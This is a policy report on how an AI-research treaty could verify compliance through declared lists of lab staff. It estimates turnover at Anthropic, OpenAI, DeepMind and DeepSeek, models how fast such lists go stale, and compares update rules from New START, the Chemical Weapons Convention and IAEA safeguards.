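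Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

Monitoring chips would still provide some evidence about research. The MIRI draft permits training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision, and inspectors would check that these used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden work. But inspectors would find it only after someone brought it into a monitored facility, perhaps years after its discovery.

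Chip checks will also take time to build. Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could cover a small number of key data centres in about a year, and that wider, more robust coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for checks built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. An agreement signed before the checks are ready would have to rely more on people and physical inspections.

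However, the small projects that chip declarations miss are also hard to detect through people. Baker and colleagues doubt that personnel checks would be robust against small-scale use of frontier models, because so few people need to be involved. Similarly, inspectors would be unlikely to interview a member of a secret ten-person research team by chance. Their best hope would again be to notice that the team's members were missing from declared projects, which a count of chips cannot show.

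### If AI does more of the research

Personnel checks depend on AI research needing a lot of people. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that automation could weaken these checks by reducing the number of staff a project needs. A government that needed fewer people would find it easier to fill a secret project with loyal ones.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The company was measuring its own product, and the figure is a share of the work, not of the jobs. A list of 5,000 names would shrink to 3,700 if every laboratory did the same research with 26 per cent fewer people, but it would not shrink at all if they kept their staff and did more research.

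The published contributor lists show no general fall in team sizes. OpenAI credited 64 per cent more people on GPT-5 than on GPT-4, while Google credited about 9 per cent fewer on Gemini 1.5 than on the first Gemini models. This is weak evidence against rapid automation, because companies decide whom to credit and all four releases came before Anthropic's announcement. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose is meant to last for decades if necessary, so if those forecasts are right, a list of human researchers would cover only part of the research for most of that time.

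Automation would strengthen the case for declaring chips in one respect. When AI systems take over research from people, the work has to run on hardware, which inspectors can count. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could also require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government that wanted to cheat would need someone to remove that training, and that person could become a whistleblower.

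Some people would remain even in a heavily automated laboratory. Baker and colleagues expect these to include its leaders, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and those who oversee AI systems. With fewer people to declare, the list would be easier to keep current, but each omission would matter more. The definition of a covered person would also have to change, because the most important person to interview might be a manager who assigns work to thousands of AI agents and has never trained a model.

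## How fast frontier AI staff join, leave and change employers

The most detailed public figures on staff moves at frontier laboratories come from Zeki Data, a British data company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki followed 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. The count includes research scientists, research and machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff, but not managers, executives or interns. The total is about four times the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimated for the top AI companies. Zeki may still have missed people who publish nothing about their jobs, but some of the engineers it counted presumably build products that no agreement would cover.

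### Hires and departures at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind

In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At Google DeepMind the ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Headcount in the same roles has grown by roughly 152 per cent a year at Anthropic, 97 per cent at OpenAI and 27 per cent at DeepMind.

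Combining the ratio of hires to departures with the growth figure gives an estimate of how many names on a list would change. The ratio alone is not enough, because a company that hires 22 people and loses one has the same ratio as a company that hires 2,200 and loses 100. Suppose a laboratory starts the year with 100 staff and grows at OpenAI's pace to 197. If it hires 5.7 people for each one who leaves, it gains 4.7 people per departure, so a gain of 97 means about 21 people left and about 118 joined.

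Converting these counts to annual rates makes companies easier to compare. The net growth rate g is the natural logarithm of one plus annual growth, which accounts for headcount changing during the year. It equals the hiring rate h minus the departure rate d. For OpenAI, g is ln(1.97), or 0.68. Since h is 5.7 times d, 4.7d equals 0.68, so the departure rate is 0.14 and the hiring rate is 0.82.

| Company | Hires per departure | Annual growth | Hiring rate | Departure rate | In a year, starting from 100 staff |
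|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 0.97 | 0.04 | 159 hires, 7 departures |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 118 hires, 21 departures |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 54 hires, 27 departures |

Meta is missing from the table because Nolan gives no growth figure for it.

These rates are rough, because the ratios cover one year or one quarter, while the growth figures appear to be averages since 2022. If OpenAI grew by only 50 per cent in 2025, its departure rate that year was about 9 per cent, not 14. DeepMind's rate is the least certain, because Zeki compiled its data in August, before the third quarter ended, and because DeepMind's ratio has fallen so far that the laboratory has probably stopped growing at its old average rate. If its growth has slowed to 13 per cent, its departure rate is about 12 per cent, half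 the figure in the table. Anthropic's departure rate depends less on the growth figure. A ratio of 22 gives a rate between 3 and 5 per cent whether its staff doubled or tripled in 2025.

Most of the changes to a personnel declaration would be additions, although news coverage concentrates on departures. Of the three companies, Anthropic loses the fewest people but would have the most changes to report. If staff are equally likely to leave at any length of service, these rates imply that 62 per cent of Anthropic's technical staff joined within the past year, as did 56 per cent of OpenAI's and 38 per cent of DeepMind's. An old list would therefore omit many more new staff than it would include people who had left, which affects how often a state should update it.

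Hiring can't continue at this rate for long, because three more years of 152 per cent growth would multiply Anthropic's technical staff by 16. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reports SignalFire's view that established companies such as Google shouldn't be expected to grow as fast as young ones. As Anthropic and OpenAI mature, departures will probably make up a larger share of their staff changes.

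Zeki also found that 25 per cent of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months joined Anthropic, 21 per cent joined Meta and 14 per cent joined OpenAI. If an agreement covered all four companies, at least 60 per cent of those leaving DeepMind should appear as new hires in another company's declaration. The remaining 40 per cent include people who left to found companies.

The number of DeepMind staff who specialise in large language models and systems that also handle images or sound is probably still rising, although their share of its staff is falling. Zeki found that these specialists made up 19.2 per cent of DeepMind's leavers but only 15.6 per cent of its joiners, which Nolan reports as a net loss. But two people join for each one who leaves, so 100 departures would remove about 19 specialists while 200 hires would bring in about 31. In June, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind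 at the time, said it still had the largest and broadest research team of any laboratory, according to The Insider's *Из Google в Anthropic переходят еще два ключевых исследователя ИИ*.

### Older retention figures

The figures journalists quote most often are older. The American venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many employees were still at a company two years after it hired them. According to Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, the Anthropic group was hired between 2021 and early 2023.

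If people leave at a constant annual rate d, the share remaining after two years is e^(−2d). Anthropic's two-year retention of 80 per cent therefore implies a departure rate of −ln(0.80)/2, or about 11 per cent a year.

| Company | Still there after two years | Departure rate implied by SignalFire | Departure rate derived from Zeki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 4% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 24% |
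| OpenAI | 67% | 20% | 14% |
| Meta | 64% | 22% | not available |

SignalFire's laboratory data ends in 2024, before the bidding for researchers peaked, so it is best treated as historical. The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals*, which covered the June 2026 departures, still repeated SignalFire's finding that engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic 11 times as often as they moved the other way, and did not mention that the analysis was a year old. The next edition, SignalFire (2026), has no retention figures for individual laboratories, but it reports that engineers at 12 large technology companies leave at about 9 per cent a year, which is a useful baseline.

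The two sources also count different people. SignalFire counted all employees, including recruitment, personnel, finance and legal staff, few of whom would be covered persons. In its 2026 edition, these staff make up about a sixth of the workforce at six frontier laboratories. The Meta figure is for the whole company because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI division separately.

Fast growth explains part of the gap for Anthropic. Zeki's ratio covers all staff, most of whom are new, whereas SignalFire followed one group for two years. Technology employees commonly receive their first shares after 12 months, so few want to leave before then. If nobody at Anthropic left in their first year, and the 20 per cent SignalFire found missing all left in their second, the departure rate across the whole staff would be about 8 per cent at Anthropic's pace of growth. That is closer to Zeki's figure but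 still twice as high.

Some of the remaining difference may be real, if Anthropic has become better at keeping people, and some may come from out-of-date profiles. Jackson writes that two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without updating their public social media accounts. Anyone counting from those accounts would wrongly place both at Anthropic and miss them at Meta. When the ratio is as high as 22, missing a few departures changes it a lot. If Anthropic hired 220 people and 15 left, but five of those 15 had not changed their profiles, an analyst would count only 10 departures and report a ratio of 22, when the true ratio was below 15.

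For DeepMind the discrepancy is in the opposite direction, and the mismatch of periods could explain all of it. With a ratio of 2 and growth of 13 per cent, Zeki's data would give the same 12 per cent departure rate as SignalFire's. The team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, provides a small independent check. Zeki reports that 13 of the paper's 29 named authors have left since it appeared in July 2021, which is also about 12 per cent a year. However, the senior departures of 2026 suggest that the current rate is higher, so 12 to 24 per cent is a reasonable range.

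Company averages can hide teams that have almost entirely dispersed. Jackson notes that 14 people wrote Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model, and only three of them were still at the company in August 2025, about two and a half years later. The group left at nearly three times the rate that SignalFire's figure implies for Meta as a whole. Recruiters can easily find people named on a famous paper, who are also the people inspectors would most want to interview.

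### Moves come in waves

At an annual departure rate of 14 per cent, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would lose about three a week if they left at a steady pace. But many of the best-known departures have come in bursts.

In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited for its new Superintelligence Labs with pay packages worth as much as $300 million over four years. It also compensated recruits for shares they gave up by leaving their old employers. Its hires included Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI. At the same time, Microsoft hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and Elon Musk's xAI hired over a dozen from Meta.

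A smaller burst of departures followed in January 2026. In the week of Barret Zoph's disputed exit from Thinking Machines Lab, Fortune reported that at least two more of the lab's researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI.

In June, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced two days apart that they were leaving Google, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, soon followed him to Anthropic. Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* reports that Zoph also changed companies that summer, only months after joining OpenAI. In August, four senior people, including Google's long-time chief scientist Jeff Dean, left together to start a company.

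Several things can cause people to leave at the same time. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, says that researchers who start companies bring friends with them. Money can also affect the timing. Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, a Swedish account of reporting by Business Insider, notes that several departures from Thinking Machines came as early staff passed the one-year mark for their shares. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, which gave outsiders a reason to join beforehand. Disputes over resources may matter too. The Insider, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that computing power intended for Shazeer's project went to DeepMind's London team shortly before he announced his departure.

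Waves of departures would complicate a verifying body's work, because when several specialists in one subject leave a laboratory in the same week, the first notices look much as they would if a government had moved the team to a secret project. The researchers who left Google in June were famous, so the press reported their destinations almost at once. A group of less prominent engineers might get no coverage, and the verifying body would have to wait for their next employers to file.

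Some of those employers may have nothing to file for months. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes reports that DeepMind prevents some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months after they stop work, while paying their normal salaries. The Insider relays Bloomberg's report that Jumper cannot start at Anthropic before 2027 for this reason. A list based on DeepMind's payroll would still show him as an employee. A register that flagged anyone who had no new employer 30 days after departure would flag him, and the authority would need a way to record that he was on paid leave between two known jobs.

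Some stays are very short. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) reports in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* that Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. His whole time at Anthropic could have fallen between two half-yearly lists of AI personnel. Axios reports that several of Meta's expensive recruits also left quickly, some for OpenAI.

Thinking Machines lost 13 of its original team of 42. According to Realtid, Meta recruited seven people from the company, while total headcount grew from just over 40 to more than 150 in a year. The company must therefore have hired at least 120 people, about nine for every original member it lost. A staff list filed at the start would have had only 29 names still correct a year later, and would have missed about four-fifths of the people then working there.

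The ranking of companies that attract AI workers also changes. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to map moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. They ranked companies by PageRank, a score that rises when workers arrive from other high-scoring companies, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, 72.6 per cent of the core companies for AI workers stayed in the core from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 per cent for other workers. In Europe the figures were 66.9 and 91.0 per cent.

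Their definition of AI work, based on keywords in job titles and descriptions, is broad enough that Walmart and General Motors rank in the American top ten for 2022. The data also ends before the current competition for frontier researchers. Even so, more than a quarter of the American companies at the centre of AI hiring in one year were outside that group the next, which suggests that a list of organisations would need regular updating.

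### Chinese laboratories

DeepSeek's technical reports provide an unusual public record of departures because they name contributors and mark those who have left with an asterisk. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) counted ten asterisks among nearly 300 research and engineering authors in April 2026. This share, about 3 per cent, is not an annual departure rate, because the list leaves out anyone who did not contribute to the model and at least three of the ten had left by December 2025, when *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) marked them as departed.

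Following the same people from one list to the next gives a better estimate. The December 2025 report lists 38 research and engineering authors whose first names begin with A to H and who have no asterisk, the mark for people who have left. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in April, marks four of them with an asterisk, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in September, marks two more. Six departures out of 38 in nine months is equivalent to about 23 per cent a year. Of the people in the same part of the alphabet on the December 2024 list in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024), about a quarter had an asterisk by September 2026, or roughly 17 per cent a year.

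These samples are small, and one fewer departure would lower the first estimate to 19 per cent. DeepSeek may also drop some people who leave from later lists without marking them as departed. Still, both estimates are close to the rates for OpenAI and DeepMind, so we have little evidence that DeepSeek's staff are much less likely to leave than their American counterparts.

The lists also grew quickly. Of the 83 names from A to H in September's list, 39 were not in April's, and one of those already had an asterisk. Some of the 39 may have come from other DeepSeek projects rather than from outside the company. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution found similar growth over a longer period, counting 223 authors on DeepSeek's first five main papers and 356 after two more. Only 31 people appeared on all seven.

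Most people who leave DeepSeek seem to stay in China. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* says at least five key researchers have left since the second half of 2025 for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. In January, Fortune wrote that Chinese laboratories were not competing with American ones for the same pool of talent. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek was seeking outside investment to persuade its researchers not to leave for rivals with higher valuations, even though it had plenty of cash.

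If that is right, most moves would begin and end within one country, where matching the two employers' notices offers the least protection. However, all of this evidence comes from one company, DeepSeek, and its lists cannot show whether Alibaba or Moonshot AI loses people at the same pace.

### Moves inside a company

None of these rates includes people who change teams without changing employer. At a large company, such moves may be as common as departures. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, ranked DeepMind's sources of recruits and put internal transfers first, ahead of Meta and Microsoft. Nolan does not say whether Zeki counts a transfer from elsewhere in Google as an arrival at DeepMind. If it does, the ratio overstates DeepMind's outside hiring. Either way, a declaration covering only DeepMind would need a new entry for each such transfer.

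The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold paper's authors within about a year. Some went to projects related to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet. Thirteen authors had left DeepMind in the five years since the paper, so more of the team may have changed projects in that one year than had left since 2021.

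DeepSeek's staff may also rotate between projects. An earlier Hoover Institution study found that only 31 of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers had worked on all five. Some of the others had joined late or left early, but many were probably working on other projects.

Whether a reassignment changes the declaration depends on how the agreement defines a covered project. If the agreement covers all of DeepMind, the entry for a scientist who moves from protein research to Gemini needs at most a new job category. If it covers only the teams that build frontier models, the declaration is incomplete from the scientist's first day on the new team until they are added, and no resignation, job advertisement or change of payroll would alert an outsider.

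## How often a list must be updated to stay accurate

At a laboratory that hires as fast as OpenAI, a staff list is noticeably wrong within a month. No published draft agreement includes a calculation of how quickly such a list becomes inaccurate, so the model below was developed for this report. It uses the hiring rate h and departure rate d estimated from Zeki Data's figures. It assumes that people join and leave at a steady pace and that every employee is equally likely to leave on any given day.

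### How a list ages

As with SignalFire's retention figures, a share e^(−dt) of the people on the list still work at the laboratory after t years, where d is the annual departure rate. The remaining entries, a share of 1 − e^(−dt), are stale.

Missing entries are measured as a share of current staff. Suppose the laboratory starts with 100 staff, all of them listed. After t years it has 100 × e^((h−d)t) staff, because hires add to the total at rate h and departures reduce it at rate d. Of the original 100, 100 × e^(−dt) remain. Dividing the second number by the first shows that the list includes a share e^(−ht) of current staff and omits a share 1 − e^(−ht). The departure rate cancels out because the model assumes that new and long-serving staff leave at the same rate.

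For OpenAI, h is 0.82 and d is 0.14. After three months ht is 0.205, and e^(−0.205) is about 0.81, so the list omits about 19 per cent of the staff.

| Age of list | OpenAI: missing | OpenAI: stale | DeepMind: missing | DeepMind: stale | Anthropic: missing | Anthropic: stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 8% | under 1% |
| 3 months | 19% | 3% | 11% | 6% | 22% | 1% |
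| 6 months | 34% | 7% | 21% | 11% | 38% | 2% |
| 12 months | 56% | 13% | 38% | 21% | 62% | 4% |

If an agreement allowed at most 5 per cent of current staff to be missing, a list would need updating after −ln(0.95)/h years. That is about 23 days at OpenAI's rates, 39 at DeepMind's and 19 at Anthropic's. If only stale entries mattered, 5 per cent of the names on an OpenAI list would be wrong after 134 days.

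Preparing the list uses up part of that time. If a company takes 14 days to compile and file its list, the list is already 14 days old when it is filed. At OpenAI's rates, the company would need to file every nine days to stay within the limit, a pace few personnel offices would tolerate for long.

### Reporting each change instead

Notices of each hire and departure are a more practical way to reach the same accuracy. Even if employers always waited until the last day of a ten-day deadline, only about 2 per cent of OpenAI's staff would be missing from the list and 0.4 per cent of the company's entries would be out of date. With the seven-day deadline proposed for a register of named people, 1.6 per cent of staff would be missing.

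Reporting each hire and departure would be a modest load. At OpenAI's rates, a group averaging 5,000 people over the year would have about 4,100 hires and 700 departures, producing 4,800 notices a year, or 19 each working day. The total would be 3,600 at DeepMind's rates and about 5,050 at Anthropic's. If the group began the year at 5,000 and nearly doubled, as OpenAI's technical staff has been doing, the total would be closer to 7,000. Requiring both the employer and the employee to file would double these numbers. Submitting a full list every 23 days would instead mean about 80,000 entries a year, nearly all of them repeated from the previous list.

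Following up departures would take more work than receiving the notices. About 60 per cent of the people who leave DeepMind go to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If the 700 leavers followed the same pattern, about 280 would not appear among those companies' new hires, and someone would have to ask them what they were doing. That would mean contacting five or six people a week, which a small office could manage.

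The weakness of notices is that an employer can forget to send one without anyone realising. If employers reported nine-tenths of OpenAI's hires on the tenth day and the rest after 180 days, the missing share would rise from about 2 per cent to more than 5 per cent. Forgotten departures are worse, because the names stay on the list. A laboratory of constant size that loses 14 per cent of its staff a year and forgets to report one departure in 20 would, after a decade, have about seven stale names for every 100 employees. Compiling a complete new list from the payroll would remove them all at once.

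### How real staff moves differ from the model

New staff are less likely to leave than other staff because many employees wait a year for their first shares, but assuming that both are equally likely to leave causes only a small error. If nobody at OpenAI left during their first year, a year-old list would omit 60 per cent of current staff instead of 56 per cent, and a three-month-old list would still omit about 19 per cent.

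Waves of departures are a bigger problem. Colleagues often leave together, so weeks with ten or more departures are far more common than they would be if people left independently. In that case, a 1,000-person laboratory with OpenAI's departure rate would have such a week about once in 40 years. A quarterly list could be accurate on Monday and wrong about an entire research group by Friday, and the verifying body might not find out for three months. If the employer sent notices, the body would learn of the departures within days.

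Averages also give every name equal weight. Nolan reports that on one afternoon in August 2026, Jeff Dean and three colleagues left Google to launch Discovery Loop, and Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Those six changes would affect only about 0.1 per cent of a list of 5,000 names, but they would matter more to an inspector than a hundred ordinary resignations. Zeki's count leaves out managers and executives, so the rates used here may not cover some of these people.

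Entries for a small group can also go out of date much faster than its employer's list as a whole. The researchers who wrote Meta's 2023 Llama paper left the company at a rate of roughly 62 per cent a year. At that rate, 14 per cent of a list of them would be out of date after three months.

A shorter deadline could apply only to a few hundred leading researchers, but someone would have to decide who they were, and a rival government would find that list more useful than the full one. A state planning to cheat would also have a reason to leave its best people in the group with the longer deadline. Shortening the deadline for everyone would take more work but would avoid ranking anybody.

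Hiring and departure rates will change. If OpenAI hired only enough people to replace those who left, it would take 134 days, instead of 23, for 5 per cent of its staff to be missing from the list. An agreement that restricted frontier research could increase departures, because companies would have less reason to keep their researchers. If half of a laboratory's staff left in the first year and nobody replaced them, 16 per cent of the list would be stale after three months and no names would be missing. An update interval chosen for the hiring boom of 2025 could therefore work poorly in the years after the agreement is signed. It would be safer for the agreement to set a maximum error and let the verifying body adjust the interval as the rates change.

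### Choosing interviewees and checking headcounts

A quarterly list is good enough for inspectors choosing whom to interview about events a year ago, because most of the people it omits had not joined by then. It is much worse for recent events, because the 19 per cent of OpenAI staff missing just before the next update would all have joined within the past three months. If a company had staffed a forbidden project with new recruits, inspectors choosing from the list would miss the people who knew about it.

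An employer could update its list when inspectors announce a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors of plants that handle certain dual-use chemicals give the state at least 48 hours' notice. A company with ordinary payroll software could produce a current list in that time, but it could also remove a few names, so inspectors would still need earlier lists for comparison.

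A headcount goes out of date at a different rate from a list of names, because arrivals and departures partly cancel out. An OpenAI list with 1,000 names would be about 185 people short after three months. At a laboratory of constant size, the total would stay correct no matter how many names were wrong. Inspectors who only want to know whether a team is larger than its government claims could therefore rely on a monthly total without names.

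Detecting a team's departure before the team can do prohibited work is much harder, because the list must then be updated in less time than the team needs to start that work. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty with plutonium and uranium.

### The IAEA's timeliness goals

The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Detecting a diversion should take roughly no longer than that. The agency derives its timeliness goals from this limit and uses them to decide how often to inspect.

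| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the conversion times and the assumptions behind them. The estimates assume that a cheating state already has every factory it needs, has tested its methods with substitute materials, and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the device.

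Even so, the goals are a compromise. A state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in ten days, but the goal allows a month for detection. The agency can also accept longer goals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material. An AI agreement could similarly relax its checks on a state with a good record, though that state's next government might not deserve the same trust.

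Nuclear inspectors also judge missing material against a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The 2022 edition distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes that much at once, from protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that add up over an accounting period. Inspectors look for abrupt diversion with checks during the year, and for protracted diversion by comparing what came in, what went out and what is left.

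A research team might lose twelve people in a week, or one a month for a year. Software that looked only for sudden waves of departures would miss the gradual loss, in which each departure looks ordinary, so the verifying body would also need yearly totals for each research group. It would have to decide how many missing people amounted to a significant quantity. Nuclear safeguards set that quantity at eight kilograms for plutonium, which is much the same wherever it comes from. There is no accepted figure for engineers, and it would depend on the skills of those who left.

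### How quickly a missing team could do forbidden work

The equivalent of conversion time would be the time between a team's departure and its first prohibited result. It depends mainly on whether the team already has chips waiting. Scher and colleagues note that frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips, so a team that had to buy and install them would probably need many months. But a verifying body should follow the IAEA's approach and assume that a hidden data centre is ready on the day the team leaves.

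The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A team with 1,000 H100 chips would reach that limit in about 29 days, assuming each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and the team achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the frontier, took about four times as much computing, which would require about 116 days on the same hardware. With the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities, a team would need about five years to reach the limit.

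With quarterly lists, a team that left just after one list would appear as missing 91 days later. After 14 days for filing and another 14 for enquiries, the authority would have its answer on about day 119. With event notices and the 30-day wait for a matching hire described earlier, it would have the answer on about day 44. Neither system would be in time to stop the team from crossing the draft's 1,000-chip limit. The notices would arrive well before the end of a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and the quarterly list shortly after it.

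When several people leave the same group together, the authority could save most of a month by asking about them as soon as the notices arrive, instead of waiting for a matching hire. If the employer filed on time, the authority would ask on day seven and might have answers by day 21. Many of these enquiries would concern new start-ups. The extra work would be small if such departures happened a few times a year at each large laboratory.

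Research into algorithms has no comparable delay. Much of it needs only a handful of chips, so a few researchers could start on the day they disappeared. No one can predict when they would succeed. No practical reporting interval could ensure that inspectors found them before they succeeded, although finding them after two months would still be better than after two years.

### Deception depends on visits more than filings

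All of these times hold only if the laboratory reports departures. If its government has told it to hide them, filing more often won't make the list more accurate, because the laboratory will repeat the same false entries each time.

The IAEA's goals apply here because they determine how often inspectors check, while declarations can be much less frequent. The equivalent check for people would be to ask to see staff chosen at random from the list. Suppose a laboratory lists 1,000 staff and 30 of them secretly work elsewhere. If inspectors asked to see 73 people chosen at random, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 30. With eight people, the chance would be a little over 20 per cent. The IAEA uses 90 and 20 per cent as its "high" and "low" probabilities of detection when it plans its samples.

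Many staff would also be away for innocent reasons on the day of an inspection. If 5 per cent were on holiday or ill, a sample of 73 would include three or four of them, and inspectors would have to wait a few days to meet each one. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with measurement errors, and usually set their tests so that no more than 5 per cent of honest accounts trigger a false alarm. Records of long leave would help, but a government could falsely record all 30 researchers as on leave, so inspectors would sometimes have to meet people recorded as absent.

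Inspectors would need to do this every month to detect the secret team within a month. That would burden both inspectors and companies more than a system of notices would.

### Update rules in three arms control agreements

Existing agreements require declarations of missiles, chemical plants and nuclear facilities rather than people, who can resign. The deadlines in these agreements are still the best available guide to what governments will accept.

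| Agreement | First declaration | Regular update | Between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Within 45 days | Every six months | Notice within five days of most changes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, for Schedule 2 plants | Within 30 days | Once a year for past activities and once for planned ones | Newly planned activity: at least five days before it starts |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Within 180 days | By 15 May each year | Exports: every quarter; corrections: at any time |

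The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries compiled their first reports into a database and updated it every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Between updates, each side had five days to report an event that changed the data. The notice gave the date, the location and the item's unique identifier, if it had one, so the other side could correct the right entry. If AI companies reported every hire within five days, a list of OpenAI's staff would be missing only about 1 per cent of them.

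Changes in the number of warheads were exempt from the five-day rule and only had to be reported in the next six-monthly update. Transfers between teams inside an AI company could plausibly be treated the same way, since they may be numerous and are hard for outsiders to see. However, a company could then move staff to a forbidden project and might not have to report the change for months.

New START required advance notice of some movements. Each side had to announce at least 48 hours ahead that a solid-fuelled missile was leaving its factory, which gave the other side time to watch by satellite. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires advance notice for Schedule 2 chemicals, which have industrial uses but could help to make weapons. A state must declare its planned activities with these chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins, and any it adds later at least five days before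 the work starts.

Employers could do the same for recruits, since they usually know the start date in advance. If they had to report each hire by that date, an honest company would have no missing entries. But it would have to tell the authorities about people who might still change their minds, some of whom might not yet have told their current employers. Requiring the notice on the first day itself would avoid most of these problems.

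The nuclear timetable would be far too slow for people. Under an Additional Protocol, a state sends its update for the previous calendar year by 15 May, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a leaflet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The information is therefore up to 135 days old when it arrives and about 500 days old just before the next update. A list of OpenAI's staff on that timetable would omit 26 per cent of them when it arrived and 68 per cent just before the next update. A list that followed the chemical convention's timetable for reports on past activities, which are due within 90 days of the end of the year, would omit almost as many, 18 per cent at first and 64 per cent later. These timetables work for buildings because a plant such as a reprocessing plant takes years to construct and doesn't move.

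### Why the agreements use both kinds of report

Event notices keep the record current for things that move or change quickly, and let the other side check them while the evidence is fresh. Full updates correct whatever the notices missed. They also commit a state to its account, even when nothing has changed. Under an Additional Protocol, a state with nothing new to report has to say so, and the NNSA leaflet lists these null declarations alongside ordinary ones. A government that has just declared no changes can't later explain an error as a notice it was about to send.

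The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) encourages states to send information before the deadline, because "a sudden flood of data on 15 May" would cause problems for the agency. A verifying body for AI could avoid this by giving each company a different filing date. When an entry changes, the guidelines have the state resubmit the whole entry with a reference to the old one, which preserves its history. This would work well for AI personnel, whose entries would change whenever they switched jobs or founded a company.

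Receiving states also need time to process changes, as the inspector lists under the nuclear treaties show. These lists are the closest that arms control has come to a regularly updated list of named people. Under the first START treaty, New START's Cold War predecessor, they included each inspector's full name, date and place of birth, and passport number if available. Either side could object to a name. According to the US State Department's *Inspection Protocol*, a state could amend its lists no more than once every 21 days, and New START lengthened this to 45. The treaties set a maximum frequency because each side had to vet the people it was about to admit, whereas an AI list would need a minimum frequency. A verifying body could accept new names every day because it would not have to approve anyone's employment.

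The IAEA assumes that an earlier entry is still valid when an update does not mention it. This is sensible for a laboratory building, but an AI agreement that applied the same rule to researchers would wrongly count anyone whose departure the employer forgot to report as still working there. An employer should instead have to confirm each name in the full update, and the verifying body should mark any unconfirmed name and ask where that person is.

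## New companies, acquired teams and mergers

A new company is the hardest case for a list organised by employer. Its founders may be among the most skilled people in the field even though it has no model, no revenue and perhaps no public name. Many definitions of a covered project would not apply to the company until months after its founders had left their old employer's list.

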